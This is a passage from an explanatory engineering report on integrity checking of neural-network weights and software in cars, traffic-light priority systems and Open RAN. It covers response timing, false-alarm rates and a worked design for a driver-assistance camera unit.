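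The result depends heavily on the assumed distance. At 60 metres, the car has only 0.4 seconds. *Process Improvements* notes that engineers often have to judge for themselves when a hazard begins, and *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 gives little guidance on dividing the interval.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Approximate time | Main difficulty |
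|---|---|---|
| Reject the command | Almost none | Doing nothing has to be safe |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Milliseconds, if it is already running | It must not depend on the altered weights |
| Restore a protected copy | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | Something else has to control the car meanwhile |
| Hand over to the driver | 2.5 seconds | The driver has to be attentive |
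| Stop | 3.5 seconds from 100 km/h with hard braking | The car may stop in front of other traffic |

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a checker that blocks driving commands outside a fixed safe range. Rejecting a command works well if the system is safe without it. A traffic light can safely keep its current signal when a request to change is rejected, but a car in a bend still needs a steering command to replace the rejected one.

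The same paper assumes an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car covers 69 metres in that time, so in the example it would reach the pedestrian just as the driver began to brake. Handing over to a driver is useful only if another controller can keep the car safe until the driver reacts.

Restoring a copy is also too slow to be the first response. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a prototype in which a car's control computers check and repair their own software. Restoring the stored software took 1.3 seconds and didn't interrupt the computer's work. But the malicious software keeps running from memory until the computer restarts, and restarting a brake controller while the car is moving could cause a collision, so a central computer chooses when to restart. Dafoe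 and colleagues don't specify how it should decide, but suggest that in less automated cars the driver could pull over first.

Weights are easier to restore than software because a device can overwrite them in memory without restarting. The device then has to check them again. According to the chipmaker Infineon, writing a new value removes a transient memory error but not a permanent fault.

Stopping takes longer at higher speeds. In one test in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an autonomous car came to a complete stop 1.07 seconds after its supervisor detected a steering fault. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop that quickly only from about 31 km/h or less.

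When a check fails in a car at speed, the most practical first response is usually to switch to a simpler controller that is already running. This gives the system time to restore the weights, alert the driver or find a safe place to stop. That time is limited too, and the guideline part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) discusses an "emergency operation tolerant time interval" alongside the fault-tolerant time interval.

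### Tampered evidence and old evidence

A system that relies on attestation can also run out of time waiting for the evidence. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for right of way. A driving simulator supplied the vehicle's position and speed, but the security equipment was real. A small computer representing the vehicle sent its hardware address and a hash of its software to a roadside computer, which compared them with a list of approved vehicles. The roadside computer also looked up the latest attestation of its own software, because a compromised roadside computer could grant any request.

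In 50 trials, the whole exchange took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% of trials finished within 559 milliseconds. Looking up the attestation accounted for only 33 milliseconds of the average. The age of the evidence added a bigger delay, since the roadside computer renewed its attestation only every 2 seconds and was configured to allow gaps of up to 10 seconds.

Nikou and colleagues give each request a time budget D, which is the distance to the junction divided by the vehicle's speed. The request has to pass three tests:

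- The attestation shows no tampering.
- The evidence is no older than a limit F when the decision is made.
- The decision takes no longer than D.

The maximum age of the evidence, F, is set equal to the decision deadline, D, so both are 1.64 seconds for a vehicle 50 metres away at 110 km/h. If the roadside computer's attestation is 1.5 seconds old when the request arrives and the decision takes 0.42 seconds, the evidence is 1.92 seconds old when the decision is made. The system refuses the request because the evidence is stale, even though the decision came in time. An ordinary yes-or-no check would have reported the roadside computer as trusted.

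The vehicle therefore has to send its request from far enough away:

minimum distance = speed · (decision time + age of the evidence at the request)

At 110 km/h and with a decision time of 559 milliseconds, a vehicle travels 17 metres between the collection of the evidence and the decision if the evidence is new, 78 metres if it is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old. Across 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, the contract held in 46 with the 2-second interval and in 24 with the 10-second interval.

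A safety-critical system should distinguish between reasons for refusal because each calls for a different remedy. Tampered evidence is a reason to isolate the computer and investigate. Stale evidence calls for a new attestation, and a late decision calls for a faster system or an earlier request. If an operator treats all three as tampering, technicians will spend time examining equipment that nobody has tampered with.

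With F equal to D, however, the system can never report a decision as late. The evidence already exists when the request arrives, so if a decision takes longer than D, the evidence is by then older than F and the system reports it as stale. An operator who wants late decisions reported as late has to set F above D or request new evidence each time.

The researchers ran the tampering cases on the equipment but calculated the stale cases from the renewal interval. The roadside computer's software, its verifier and the decision program all ran on one machine, so an attacker who controlled that machine could have ignored a failed attestation. The time budget leaves out the time the lights need to change, so all the minimum distances are too short for a real junction.

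### Checking applications every five seconds

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) tested periodic checking on Open RAN, a mobile phone network design that lets operators combine equipment and control applications from different companies. These applications do tasks such as steering traffic between antennas, and they need not contain a neural network.

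Every five seconds, the controller sent an application a random number. The application hashed its program in memory together with this number, and the controller compared the result with its own calculation from a trusted copy. The first check was slower than later ones because the controller had to read the trusted copy from disk. It took about 22 milliseconds for an 8.5-megabyte application and 38 milliseconds for a 16-megabyte one. Later checks took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, or 11 milliseconds for the larger application, which is about 0.2% of the five-second interval.

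The checks detected all the code the researchers injected. But an altered application can run for up to five seconds before the next check. Applications of this kind make a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so it could make between 5 and 500 decisions in that time. Brief disruption may be acceptable in a phone network, but five seconds is far too long for the car in the pedestrian example.

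The response depends on what the application can do. The controller reports every failure. It may block an application that manages connections but let one that only reads data continue with restrictions. *rApp/xApp Attestation*, a follow-up by Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), suggests that operators could also set thresholds for repeated failures.

The follow-up checked a 10-megabyte application in under 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. It skipped memory that the application can write to, because the contents may change legitimately, so it missed changes there. Programs often load a network's weights into such memory, so a manufacturer who copies the method has to add the weights to the check explicitly.

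### How many alarms are false?

If each of 100,000 vehicles runs four checks a day, the fleet runs 400,000 checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the fleet averages one false alarm every two and a half days. If one in a thousand does, the fleet averages 400 a day, and the average vehicle has one about every eight months.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often someone alters a car. Suppose someone alters one car a month and the check always detects it. At the lower false-alarm rate, there are 12 false alarms a month, so one alarm in 13 is real. At the higher rate, there are 12,000 false alarms a month, and workshops would soon learn to ignore them.

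More frequent checks need a lower false-alarm rate. A car that checks its weights twice a second during an hour of driving makes 7,200 checks a day, and the fleet makes 720 million. One false alarm per million checks would mean 720 a day. To keep the total at 0.4 a day, the rate has to fall to about one in 1.8 billion. An exact hash comparison can plausibly achieve this, because unaltered weights always give the same hash unless the hardware misreads them. Test inputs close to a decision boundary are less suitable here, since rounding can change the network's answers.

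Repeating a failed check can also reduce alarms. If two checks fail independently with a probability of one in a thousand each, both fail in one case in a million, which cuts 400 alarms a day to 0.4. However, the extra time for the second check has to fit into the fault-tolerant interval.

Repeating the check doesn't help if the reference value is wrong. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating system updates caused attestation failures. If a manufacturer sends out new weights with the old hash, all 100,000 cars fail the check at once and keep failing it. Sending each update to a few hundred cars first would reveal the mistake before it reached the whole fleet.

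### Provoking an alarm on purpose

If a car stops whenever an integrity check fails, an attacker can stop it by changing any of the network's weights. This is much easier than finding a change that produces a particular wrong decision. Lowering the false-alarm rate doesn't prevent this attack, because the weights really have changed.

Cloud servers have the same weakness. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), the system detected a forbidden change in under a second and cut the server off from the others after about three seconds. Disconnection contains a compromised server, but it also lets an attacker who can alter one monitored file disconnect a healthy service.

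An attacker may be able to make the system refuse an ambulance through heavy network traffic alone, without altering anything. Nikou and colleagues did not attempt an attack, but when they flooded their network with about 17,000 messages a second, the average decision time rose to 539 milliseconds in seven trials. The slowest decision took 656 milliseconds, just over the 654.5 milliseconds available to a vehicle 20 metres away at 110 km/h.

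A compromised checker can also report a healthy computer as compromised. In Dafoe and colleagues' design, the computers in a car check one another, and a compromised one can corrupt a correct answer before verifying it. Its report doesn't count if it has already failed its own check. If a compromised checker fails its own check with 90% probability, one such checker can raise a false alarm in at most 10% of cases, and two can do so in at most 19%. The researchers consider the effect small because the reported computer restarts only at a safe time.

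Designers can limit such attacks by making the first response mild and reversible, such as reloading the weights while a simpler controller drives. An attacker could then trigger reloads repeatedly, so the system should count failures and keep the network switched off after the second or third. The simpler controller also needs thorough testing, because an attacker may raise an alarm to make the car use it.

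### A worked design for a camera unit

One example is a driver-assistance unit with no internet connection. Its camera's neural network has 26 megabytes of weights. A driver supervises, and a separate radar system can brake the car using ordinary software. A workshop installs updates. The unit keeps a spare copy of the approved package in storage that the camera software cannot write to. The figures for this unit are illustrative.

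| Stage | Check | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The manufacturer tests the exact package on the car's chip, then hashes and signs it | Don't release the package |
| Update | The unit verifies the signature, product name and version number, then runs test images with known answers | Keep the current version and tell the workshop |
| Start | The unit loads the package into memory and compares its hash with the signed one | Load the spare copy and check again. If that fails, leave the camera network off and warn the driver |
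| Driving | The unit hashes all the weights in memory every half-second | Use the radar alone, warn the driver and reload the weights |

The unit has little time at the start of a trip, because car control computers typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Dafoe and colleagues. Loading 26 megabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes 52 milliseconds, and hashing them at the speed measured in the Open RAN study takes another 17. That study used a server processor, so a car's chip may need longer. The radar brake can start first, and the camera network can join it once the check has passed. The unit could instead check the package when the driver switches the car off, but someone could then alter it while the car is parked.

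During driving, hashing the weights every half-second would use about 3.5% of a processor as fast as the server's. If the unit needs 0.1 seconds to stop using the network's answers, an altered network can run for about 0.6 seconds. This is within the 0.8 seconds available in the pedestrian example, provided the radar detects the pedestrian. That would be too long if the pedestrian appeared at 60 metres.

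After a failed check on the road, the unit proceeds as follows:

1. It ignores the camera network, leaves the radar brake active and tells the driver.
2. It saves the altered weights for investigators, then overwrites them with the spare copy.
3. It checks the new weights and uses the network again if they match.
4. If another check fails on the same trip, it leaves the network off until a workshop has examined the car.

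If a check doesn't finish on time, the last result is stale, so the unit should stop using the network in this case too. But it should log the event as a delay rather than as tampering, and repeat the check before reloading anything.

This fallback relies on the driver. A car without a driver would need a second system, with its own sensors and weights, that can steer to a safe place and stop.

Because the unit is offline, the manufacturer learns of a failed check only when the car visits a workshop. If each car visits once a year and someone alters ten of them, the first will reach one after about a month on average.
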